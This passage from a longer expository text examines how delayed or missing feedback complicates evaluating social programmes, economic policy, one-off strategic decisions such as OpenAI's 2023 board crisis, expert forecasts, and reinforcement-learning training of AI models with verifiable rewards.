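*Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Sanbonmatsu, Kling and colleagues) tested more than 5,000 children four to seven years after the lottery and found no significant effect on reading or mathematics at any age, although many researchers had expected better neighbourhoods to help children at school and parents at work. After 10 to 15 years, *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2013) still found no effect on test scores, even for children who had been below school age at the start, and none on parents'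 earnings. Adults were healthier and happier, however, and moving with the experimental voucher cut the share with diabetes by about half.

Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then linked the families to tax records up to 2012. They split the children by age because a separate study of more than five million families had suggested that each childhood year in a better area adds to later earnings. Among children under 13 at the time of the lottery, the experimental group earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group.

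That average includes the 52% whose families never used the voucher. If an unused voucher has no effect, the whole gain went to the 48% who moved, and dividing $1,624 by 0.48 gives about $3,400. Chetty and colleagues estimate $3,477, or 31% of what the control group earned. The younger children were also more likely to go to college. Children aged 13 to 18 at the lottery seem to have ended up slightly worse off, perhaps because the move cut them off from friends, though the difference could be due to chance.

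The earlier evaluations had missed the gain for three reasons, which Chetty and colleagues reproduced with the tax data:

| Children and earnings compared | Effect of being offered the experimental voucher, per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at the lottery, earnings at 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
| All ages together, earnings at 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$303 | $578 |
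| Under 13 at the lottery, earnings at 24 or older, 2008 only | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| Under 13 at the lottery, earnings at 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |

The problem in the third row was noise. In 2008 the estimate was already as large as it would be later, but so few of the younger children had turned 24 that it could easily have been due to chance. Waiting for more of them to reach that age solved this. Adding more families would not have fixed the other two rows, because they mixed two groups with opposite effects or measured earnings before careers had begun.

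The result for younger children is unlikely to have arisen by chance from comparing many subgroups. Chetty and colleagues had a specific hypothesis before they looked, and when they reshuffled the lottery results 5,000 times, fewer than 1% of the reshuffles produced a subgroup with such strong results across five outcomes. The evidence for earnings alone is weaker. A joint test across age, city, sex and race gave a p-value of 0.11 for individual earnings, compared with 0.02 for college attendance.

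Studies of other housing programmes have found similar results. *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) examined HOPE VI, a federal programme that replaced run-down public housing with mixed-income developments. According to Business Report's *Study*, adults' earnings barely improved, but children who grew up in the new developments earned about 16% more.

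An overseer who had judged Moving to Opportunity by test scores would have ended it, and researchers could easily repeat that mistake with a newer programme that helps families in Washington State move to better areas. Miller and Verma (2026), in *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, registered a follow-up of the newer programme that will run for up to seven years and measure parents' earnings and children's school performance. Neither measure revealed the benefits of Moving to Opportunity, so a finding of no effect would be weak evidence about what the children will earn.

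### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten trial

Early results from Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme were too favourable. The programme takes four-year-olds from low-income families for at least five and a half hours a day. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites with more applicants than places chose children by lottery, and Durkin and colleagues followed 2,990 of the children.

At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, children who had attended scored higher on tests of literacy, language and mathematics. The researchers could test only the 1,076 children whose parents had agreed, but a separate Tennessee study that used the birthday cutoff also found gains, which compared well with those in more than a dozen other states. By the end of kindergarten, a year later, most of the advantage was gone. In third grade, at about age nine, the children who had won a place scored lower than the control group in mathematics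 and science. In sixth grade they were further behind and also had more disciplinary offences, worse attendance and more special education placements.

A state official who looked at the first-year tests would have seen that two sound methods both showed the programme working, and that result was correct for the first year. The birthday method could not have detected the later losses, because its comparison group disappears after twelve months.

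The trial compared the programme with whatever care the other families arranged. Among children whose parents the researchers interviewed, 63% of those who did not attend were looked after at home, and most of the rest went to another preschool or childcare centre. In a similar lottery in Boston, 72% of the control group attended a different site of the same programme, so the finding of no difference in third grade is weak evidence on whether preschool itself helps.

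Even the sixth-grade results may not be final. In two small, intensive preschool trials from the 1960s and 1970s, Perry and Abecedarian, children who attended did better as adults in work, education and health. A 2009 comparison of siblings found that Head Start, the federal preschool programme, also had benefits in adulthood, although gains on tests had faded. When other researchers followed the same families for longer, the benefits shrank, and the effects on children who attended more recently were mostly negative. Moving to Opportunity's earnings gains appeared from age 24, and the Tennessee children are now in their early twenties, so their tax records may soon be informative.

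The programme has since changed. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that the first findings contributed to a 2016 state law that requires, among other things, research-based curricula. A legislator who reads the sixth-grade results is therefore learning about an earlier version of the programme.

### The surrogate index

Economists have tried to shorten the wait by combining several early measurements into a "surrogate index" that forecasts the late outcome (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025, *The Surrogate Index*). This requires data from an experiment too recent to show the late outcome, and older records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome. The older records need not include who received the treatment.

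Let Y be the late outcome, S the early measurements and X what researchers knew about each person beforehand. In the older records, they estimate the average outcome for people with each combination of S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Researchers calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment. The estimated effect is the treatment group's average index minus the control group's.

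Suppose that in older records, being employed 18 months after losing a job is associated with an employment rate 40 percentage points higher over the next nine years, and each extra $1,000 of quarterly earnings is associated with another 2 points. If a new programme raises employment at 18 months by 10 points and quarterly earnings by $500, its predicted effect on long-term employment is 0.40 × 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 5 points.

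The forecast is correct on average if three assumptions hold:

- Assignment to treatment is random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for X.
- The treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, and no hidden cause drives both. This is Prentice's condition, applied to a whole set of surrogates.
- The link between early measurements and late outcome is the same in the older records as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

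Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme of the late 1980s. In Riverside County, a lottery had assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average. Athey and colleagues set that result aside and built an index from 13,725 people in three other counties. The table compares the index's forecasts with those of a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

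| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After six quarters, the index was almost exactly right, while the simple method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the early gains later faded. But an official in 1990 would not have known to stop at six quarters, and after three the index was a third too low.

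The comparability assumption failed a statistical check because people in Riverside worked slightly less than the index predicted. The forecast still held because an error that is the same for everyone cancels when researchers subtract one group from the other. Without the second assumption, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so if researchers drop either assumption, the data cannot show whether the programme helped.

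Later tests have been mixed. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the index to nine long trials in poorer countries. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the early measurements missed some of the ways the programmes helped. An index that predicted outcomes well in the older records was no less biased. The index can also overestimate effects. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how people who do well early may receive further help, and the index then counts the results of that help as results of their early success.

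Technology companies can test the method far more often because they regularly show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), the index agreed with Netflix's longer-term results about 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but the index only shortened the wait from two months to two weeks, and agreement is easy when many tests show no effect.

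Reversals like Tennessee's also occur online. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook once weakened its clickbait filters for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The 26 experts at the workshop behind the paper considered such reversals rare, but concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

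An index built from test scores would probably have failed in both trials described above. In Moving to Opportunity, the scores did not change, so the index would have predicted no gain in earnings. In Tennessee, the first-year scores rose, so it would have predicted better results in sixth grade. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several trials, which would help with programmes that resemble those already tested. An overseer has least reason to trust an index from the library when the policy is unfamiliar.

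### When the data are in and researchers still disagree

Even when all the results are available, researchers may disagree about them. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Analysis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked them all whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and health care.

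The teams submitted more than 1,200 statistical models. About 25% showed a significant fall in support, 17% a significant rise, and 58% no clear effect. The overall conclusions were just as divided, with some teams submitting more than one:

| Conclusion about the hypothesis | Number |
|---|---|
| Reject it | 54 |
| Support it | 23 |
| The data cannot test it | 12 |

The teams had to choose which countries and years to include, which other causes to adjust for and how to measure immigration. Breznau and colleagues coded more than a hundred such decisions, which together explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. In a later analysis of the same experiment, *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Borjas and Breznau found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams who opposed it.

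Another twenty years of surveys would make each team's estimate more precise, but most of the teams would still disagree, because nobody assigned immigrants to countries at random and the data can't show which adjustments are right. A lottery leaves analysts with far fewer choices, but it still leaves some. Moving to Opportunity looked like a failure or a success depending on how the researchers grouped the children.

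### Three trials of AI tutors

A quick, well-run trial can answer a question about one school system and still be a poor guide to the next. Three randomized trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, gave very different results:

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of Google's Gemini tutor | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress |
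| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee, using the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor | Small gains, similar to those from the site without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course |

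How much pupils used the tutor probably explains part of the difference between the first two. Teachers in Sierra Leone built the tutor into their lessons, while pupils in Tennessee rarely opened it. If a tutor raises users' scores by 0.26 standard deviations but only one pupil in ten uses it, the average gain is 0.026, and a school system would need about 23,000 pupils per group to detect it.

Low use cannot explain the university result, because an unused tutor would leave grades unchanged. Students there may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise, but the average alone is not enough to identify the reason. The three trials differ in age group, country, tutor and method of teaching, so a head teacher elsewhere cannot tell which difference matters. The average of the three results would not describe any of the settings. A small trial in the head teacher's own school system would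 be more useful and take only a term.

All three measured early results. In Sierra Leone, the stronger pupils gained most, and nobody yet knows whether the gains will last longer than those of Tennessee's four-year-olds. Google was also testing its own product there, so an independent repetition would be useful.

### National economic policy

A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it cannot randomly assign different rates to different groups and compare the results. It also raises the rate because of what it expects the economy to do. If it raises the rate whenever a boom is about to end, a recession will follow most increases even if the increases have no effect.

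The economists Christina and David Romer have tried to get around this by reading the records of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* (2023), they found only about ten large policy changes between 1946 and 2016 that were not a response to current or expected output and employment. By the sample-size formula given earlier, comparing ten such episodes with ten ordinary periods has 80% power only for effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. Romer and Romer found significant effects because the changes they studied were large, but ten episodes would not be enough to judge a small adjustment.

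They also identified a probable new episode in 2022, and expected it to reduce inflation and output substantially in 2023 and 2024. Inflation fell, but the American economy grew by almost 3% in each year. Higher rates may matter less than they used to, or recovering supply chains, government spending and immigration may have offset their effect. Economists cannot rerun those years without these other factors to find out which explanation is right.

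When only one country adopts a policy, researchers sometimes estimate what would have happened without it by using a weighted average of other countries. They choose the weights so that the average closely tracks the country's economy before the change. *The Costs of Economic Nationalism* (Born, Müller and colleagues, 2019) used this method to estimate that Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union had reduced its output by 1.7% to 2.5% by the end of 2018. The estimate assumes that nothing else set Britain apart in those years. That assumption is much harder to believe from 2020 onward, because the pandemic hit each country differently just as Britain was leaving.

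The pension bill has all of these problems and a longer delay. The academy could ask for a trial of one part, such as offering the new savings accounts to some workers chosen at random. It would learn within a few years whether those workers save more, but not how the accounts will perform over forty years or what happens to wages when everybody retires later.

### The five measures

- Delay: weeks or months for test scores, and about two decades for the effect of a childhood programme on adult earnings. A surrogate index can shorten the wait, as it did from nine years to 18 months in Riverside.
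- Cost: modest for researchers when tax or school records already exist. Large programmes are expensive to run, and families bear the harm if a programme turns out badly, as Tennessee's seems to have done.
- Error: low for a large lottery, as far as the people and years it covers are concerned. Early results can mislead in either direction. Without a lottery or a good natural experiment, the answer may depend heavily on who analyses the data.
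- Repeatability: moderate for local programmes, which other cities can try, though never with the same families in the same economy. A country can rarely repeat a national policy under comparable conditions.
- Coverage: the outcomes that someone recorded, for the people who took part. Trials usually miss effects on everyone else, such as the existing residents of the areas that families in Moving to Opportunity moved to.

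## Strategy and institutional design: choices whose results are seen once

Researchers who study a national policy can often compare it with similar policies in other countries, but generals, company directors and people who draft constitutions may have no close comparison. They see the result of only the option they choose, and unlike a Go program, they cannot return to the same position and try another move.

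In June 1944 General Dwight Eisenhower had to decide when to launch the Allied invasion of Normandy. Bad weather had already forced him to postpone it from 5 June, but his chief meteorologist, James Stagg, predicted a brief improvement on the 6th. Eisenhower went ahead and the landings succeeded. The next suitable tides came around 19 June, when a severe storm struck the Channel and wrecked one of the two artificial harbours off the beaches. His choice looks excellent today partly because of that storm, which nobody knew about when he made it. The storm is therefore not evidence of how well he and his advisers reasoned, and Stagg's forecast may have been partly lucky.

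A single success is weak evidence of skill. Suppose that skilled boards of directors succeed with 60% of their mergers and unskilled ones with 40%, and that a particular board is equally likely to be either. One success raises the probability that it is skilled from 50% to 60%. The probability reaches 95% only when successes outnumber failures by eight. A skilled board would need 40 mergers on average to get there, or 200 years at one large merger every five years.

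### Getting more out of one case

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe two strategies organisations use to learn from events they rarely or never experience. An organisation can examine each event in more detail, or it can also study events that almost happened or might have happened.

A company that has made only one merger can learn more from it by looking beyond the final profit to which early forecasts were wrong, how many key employees left and whether the two companies' computer systems worked together. It can also ask people with different interests, since engineers and accountants will notice different problems.

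These details help explain what happened, but they all come from the same merger. If their correlation is 0.5, by the formula for pupils who share a class, even a thousand of them provide no more information than two independent observations.

Airlines use the second strategy when they study near-collisions, which are much more common than crashes. Armies use it when they play war games. But a near-collision is hard to interpret. It may show that the system is dangerous, because two aircraft came so close, or that it is safe, because the pilots avoided the crash.

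Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) prove a related mathematical limit in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. Without assumptions about how events are distributed, no method can use a sample of past events to estimate the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen and guarantee that the error is small relative to that probability. An airline that has never had a crash likewise has to assume something about how often near-collisions turn into real ones.

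Organisations also need their members to agree on what happened, and agreement can be easier to reach than the truth. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* concludes that the methods organisations use guarantee neither agreement nor truth.

March, Sproull and Tamuz observe that the way organisations make decisions tends to produce expectations that are too optimistic. Suppose a company considers five equally good merger targets and estimates the value of each with a standard error of $10 million. If it picks the one with the highest estimate, it will overestimate that target's value by nearly $12 million on average. When the merger disappoints, the directors may blame the managers who carried it out, although they did nothing wrong.

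### Judging decisions by their results

People tend to rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey tested this in a series of experiments reported in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988).

In the first, 20 students read about medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking behind them on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If the longer life expectancy applies to those who survive, the operation gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 without it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all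 the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether results should affect the ratings, and seven said no. Four of the eight also believed they had ignored the results, but the ratings of all four showed the bias.

A physician might have known something that the description left out. Another experiment avoided this problem by using bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their rating of the safe choice also fell from 15.1 to 9.3 when they learned that the gamble would have won.

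The original groups were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

Results are useful evidence when the overseer does not know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey point out that a space-shuttle accident is a good reason to suspect bad decisions. Results also improve estimates of the odds for similar decisions later, though a one-off decision has none. Outcome bias is giving the result more weight than these uses justify. An overseer can reduce it by assessing the decision in writing before the result is known.

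### Synthetic control and German reunification

The estimate of what Britain's vote to leave the European Union cost came from a method called synthetic control, which compares the affected country with a weighted average of others. *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2011) used the same method to estimate what German reunification in 1990 cost West Germans.

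Let x_m be West Germany's value for characteristic m before 1990, such as its inflation rate, and let x_jm be the value for country j. The researchers choose country weights w_j that are at least zero and add up to one, so as to minimise

Σ_m v_m (x_m − Σ_j w_j x_jm)²,

where v_m is larger for characteristics that predict income better. The estimated effect in a later year t is West Germany's income minus the weighted average of the others:

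Y_t − Σ_j w_j Y_jt.

No weight can be negative or above one, so the average always lies within the range of values for real countries. Ordinary regression has no such restriction, and here it gave several countries negative weights.

The final version of the study, published in 2015, had 16 countries to choose from. Its mix was 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands. The table gives some of the characteristics before reunification, as corrected by Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), in *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum*:

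| | West Germany | Weighted mix | Average of the 16 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | $15,809 | $15,802 | $15,038 |
| Trade as a share of GDP | 56.8% | 56.9% | 35.3% |
| Inflation | 2.6% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Investment rate | 27.0% | 27.0% | 25.7% |

The mix was an average of other countries, so it could not match West Germany's inflation rate, which was the lowest of all.

Income in West Germany and in the weighted mix of other countries followed almost the same path from 1960 to 1990. The two stayed close for two more years, perhaps because East Germans were buying western goods, and then West Germany fell behind. *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, a university tutorial that repeats the estimate, puts GDP per person in 2003 at $28,855 in West Germany and $32,320 in the mix, a shortfall of about 11%. Looser rules for the weights reduce the gap from $3,465 to as little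 as $2,380, or about 8%.

Abadie and colleagues ran two kinds of placebo test to see whether such a gap could arise by chance. They first pretended that reunification had happened in 1970 or 1980, and no gap appeared. Then they pretended that it had happened in each of the other countries. For every country, they divided the typical error of its mix after 1990 by the typical error before 1990, and West Germany had the highest ratio. With the 17 countries in the final version, that corresponds to a p-value of 1/17, or about 6%. This is the lowest value the test can give with so few countries, so no result could have reached the usual 5% level.

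Klößner, Kaul and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, later found that the weights changed if they used different software or listed the countries in a different order. The main estimate barely moved, but it depended heavily on the United States. Without that country, the shortfall in 2003 fell from about 11% to 8%, and West Germany's ratio fell from 14.9 to 8.2, below Norway's 12.7. At least two of the remaining 16 countries, including West Germany itself, then had a ratio at least as high as West Germany's, so the p-value was at least 12.5%.

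The choice of countries may also have favoured a large effect. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, objects that the study left out countries that did badly in the 1990s. Abadie and colleagues excluded Finland and Sweden because of their financial crises, and reported that both would have received zero weight anyway. If so, leaving them out did not change the estimate, but it may have lowered the p-value, because a country with a deep recession might have shown just as large a gap in the placebo test.

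Francis also noticed that the study had measured income in current dollars while describing the figures as adjusted for inflation. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller acknowledged the error in *Erratum* (2025), ten years after the study was published. They found that dividing all the figures by a common price index left the percentage effect almost unchanged. Francis used a different kind of adjustment, which values output at the prices of a chosen reference year. Only eight of the 44 possible years gave a p-value below 10%.

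West Germany probably lost income, since nearly every variant of the estimate shows a loss, but its size is uncertain and chance remains a possible explanation. The estimate may be too low if reunification harmed Austria, which makes up almost half of the comparison mix, or too high if it helped Austria. The study doesn't show whether reunification was a good decision, because it leaves out East Germans, whose old economic statistics are unreliable, and the value of their political freedom.

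The method also needs a long record before the event and similar cases that the event did not affect, and a new kind of institution has neither. Abadie (2021) warns against applying the method without regard to such requirements.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors and capped their returns, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and they could put that mission ahead of profit. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. For four years the board had no serious public conflict with the chief executive, so outsiders could hardly tell whether it could use its control in practice.

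On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no details. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board.

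Some observers concluded that the design had failed. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in computing that Microsoft could stop supplying. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who lost their seats, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

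Others blamed the way the board used its power. It had not prepared the staff, Microsoft or a lasting successor, and it did not publish its evidence. If it had done these things, it might have kept enough employees on its side. On a more favourable reading of the outcome, a handful of directors with little accountability made a mistake, and employees and investors corrected it within five days.

The crisis may not even have tested the design for its intended purpose. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, trust and safety are hard to separate here, because a board cannot oversee safety without accurate information.

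All of these readings fit the events of those five days. The events do show that the power to dismiss a chief executive was not enough to make the dismissal last. No one can test whether a better-prepared board would have changed the result, because the week can't be rerun. OpenAI also changed its structure in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit holds a minority stake but appoints the directors.

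A rehearsal could have exposed part of the weakness earlier. If the directors had asked in 2022 how they would respond to most employees threatening to leave for Microsoft, they would have seen that they had no answer. March and colleagues recommend imagining events like this, and the exercise takes only an afternoon.

### When expert judgment can replace the missing result

If an overseer cannot wait for the result, the obvious alternative is to ask someone with good judgment. The psychologist Robin Hogarth argued in *Educating Intuition* (2001) that experience improves judgment only in some environments. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt and accurate. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading. (Hogarth's term is separate from Rittel and Webber's "wicked problems", although planning problems often provide this sort of feedback.)

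Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues, without washing between patients, and repeatedly predicted typhoid. The predictions came true because the physician's hands were spreading the disease, and every confirmed case made the physician more confident in a worthless method.

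Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began from opposite positions on expert intuition. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were often right, while Kahneman had studied experts who were confident and wrong. They agreed to trust an intuition only where the environment is predictable and the person has had enough practice with good feedback. Confidence is not a reliable substitute for either condition. People can also be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. Psychotherapists, for instance, learn quickly how a patient responds to a remark, but seldom find out how the patient is doing years later.

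Slow feedback therefore removes the check on an option and also prevents the overseer from developing the judgment that might have replaced that check. A weather forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain gets more than 10,000 results in a thirty-year career, while a minister whose decisions take ten years to show their effects gets perhaps three, all mixed with other causes. More years in office may make the minister better at passing laws, because feedback on that comes quickly, without improving the laws themselves.

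### How well experts forecast political events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured this kind of judgment for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the mid-1980s to 2003, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living made about 27,000 forecasts. They typically gave a probability for each of three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Some forecasts were for one or two years ahead and others for five or ten.

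On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better. Events that experts called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not happen. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than well-informed outsiders. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

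Forecasters did better in a later tournament with shorter-range questions. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, invited five teams to answer about 500 questions over four years. Most of the questions, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date, closed within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team of several thousand volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. Its combined forecasts beat those of the official control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The researchers named the most accurate 2% of volunteers "superforecasters". Around 70% of them kept that status the following year, which would be extremely unlikely by luck alone.

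Forecasters can show such skill only because tournaments include so many questions. Organisers use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose some events happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who always says 80% has 0.22. By the same convention of 5% significance and 80% power, telling the two forecasters apart takes about 660 questions with independent results. A tournament can reach that number in a few years if its questions close within months. If the questions took ten years to close, organisers would have to ask them all at once and wait a decade for the results.

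Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they extend. In Tetlock's first study, accuracy fell towards chance at around five years. The decline is slower for some subjects. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues reviewed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some for as far as 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

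Skill on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. A single miss is weak evidence, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks.

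Critics have questioned both of Tetlock's projects. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the first study tested experts only on questions they disagree about, leaving out easy questions on which they would have easily beaten non-experts. His objection fairly limits the claim that expertise is useless, though the decisions that reach an overseer are often the disputed ones. Nassim Taleb has argued that yes-or-no questions miss the size of rare events, which matters most. A forecaster can have an excellent Brier score and still fail to warn of the one war or financial crisis that outweighs everything else.

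The widely repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information by 30% is also weaker than it sounds. In a 2022 review of the evidence, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin pointed out that the superforecasters' forecasts had been combined using a better method than the analysts' forecasts, which accounts for part of the gap.

An overseer who wants to use forecasters for a one-off choice also cannot check all of their forecasts. The academy could ask them for the share of pensioners in poverty in 2060 if the pension bill passes, and again if it fails. Only one of these forecasts can ever be scored, because the bill will either pass or fail, so the academy can never check the difference between them, which is what it needs to know. The same is true when an AI system makes the forecasts. A good record on questions that resolve quickly is some reason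 to listen to a forecaster, but answering those questions is a different task from predicting the effect of the bill.

### The five measures

- Delay: days for a sudden crisis such as OpenAI's, and decades for a constitution or a political union. Researchers were still revising the estimate for German reunification 35 years after the event.
- Cost: low for analysis, rehearsals and forecasts. The only full test is to carry out the decision, with everything that depends on it at risk.
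- Error: high and hard to measure. Luck can hide a bad decision or spoil a good one, and people judge decisions by their results even when they try not to. Experts' forecasts are useful over months but come close to chance at around five years on many political questions.
- Repeatability: almost none. Similar cases elsewhere sometimes provide a rough comparison, and war games and near misses provide a weaker one.
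- Coverage: in principle the result includes everything the overseer cares about, but nobody can say how much of it the decision caused. Methods that try to separate the causes, such as synthetic control, cover only a few measured outcomes.

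## How AI systems perform with and without fast checks

A fast check helps an overseer judge what an AI system proposes. It also helps a developer build the system, because much of today's training consists of having a model try a task many times and checking the results.

### Training on verifiable rewards

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. Further training then uses tasks that come with a checker, such as mathematics problems with known answers. A common method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each step works like this:

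1. The model writes several answers to the same question. It picks words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The checker gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program calculates how far each reward lies from the group's average, in standard deviations: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of r) / (standard deviation of r).
4. The program adjusts the model so that the words in answers with a positive Aᵢ become slightly more likely, and the words in answers with a negative Aᵢ slightly less likely. A limit on each adjustment stops the model from changing too much at once.

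If two of eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing answer gets A = 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can learn methods that no person wrote down.

The model has to succeed occasionally, because if all eight answers to a question fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will get a mix of passes and failures in 57% of groups of eight, compared with 8% of groups if it solves the problem 1% of the time. Developers therefore need large collections of problems of suitable difficulty, which mathematics and programming already had.

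*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers to each question, for a total of about 5.3 million checked answers. The model's score on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 16% to more than 70%.

Each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. The table shows how long a developer would wait for results over 10,400 steps if all the checks within a step ran at the same time.

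| Check | Delay per step | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an answer with an answer key | 1 second | 3 hours |
| Running a test suite | 10 minutes | 72 days |
| Testing compounds on cells | 4 days | 114 years |
| Phase II drug trial | 3.6 years | 37,000 years |

A developer could use fewer steps, but even 100 steps with the cell assay would take more than a year. For some checks, cost is a bigger obstacle than delay. Running 5.3 million checks would cost $53,000 at one cent each and $5.3 billion at $1,000 each.

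### Wei's claim

Wei's essay on verification proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. "Proportional" is best read loosely, since nobody has a scale for either quantity. Wei judges ease of verification by the five properties in Wei's list, and expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

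Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had sped up on three measures, which draw mainly on programming and mathematics. It notes that a computer can easily check answers in both fields, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

However, this comparison between fields is weak evidence for the effect of fast checks, because programming and mathematics have other advantages. Developers chose to concentrate on them, both have a great deal of written material to learn from, and there is a lot of money to be made in programming. The experiments with faulty checkers are better evidence, because only the checker changed while the model and the problems stayed the same. In the runs by Rad and colleagues, the model improved far more with a perfect checker than with one whose verdicts carried no information.

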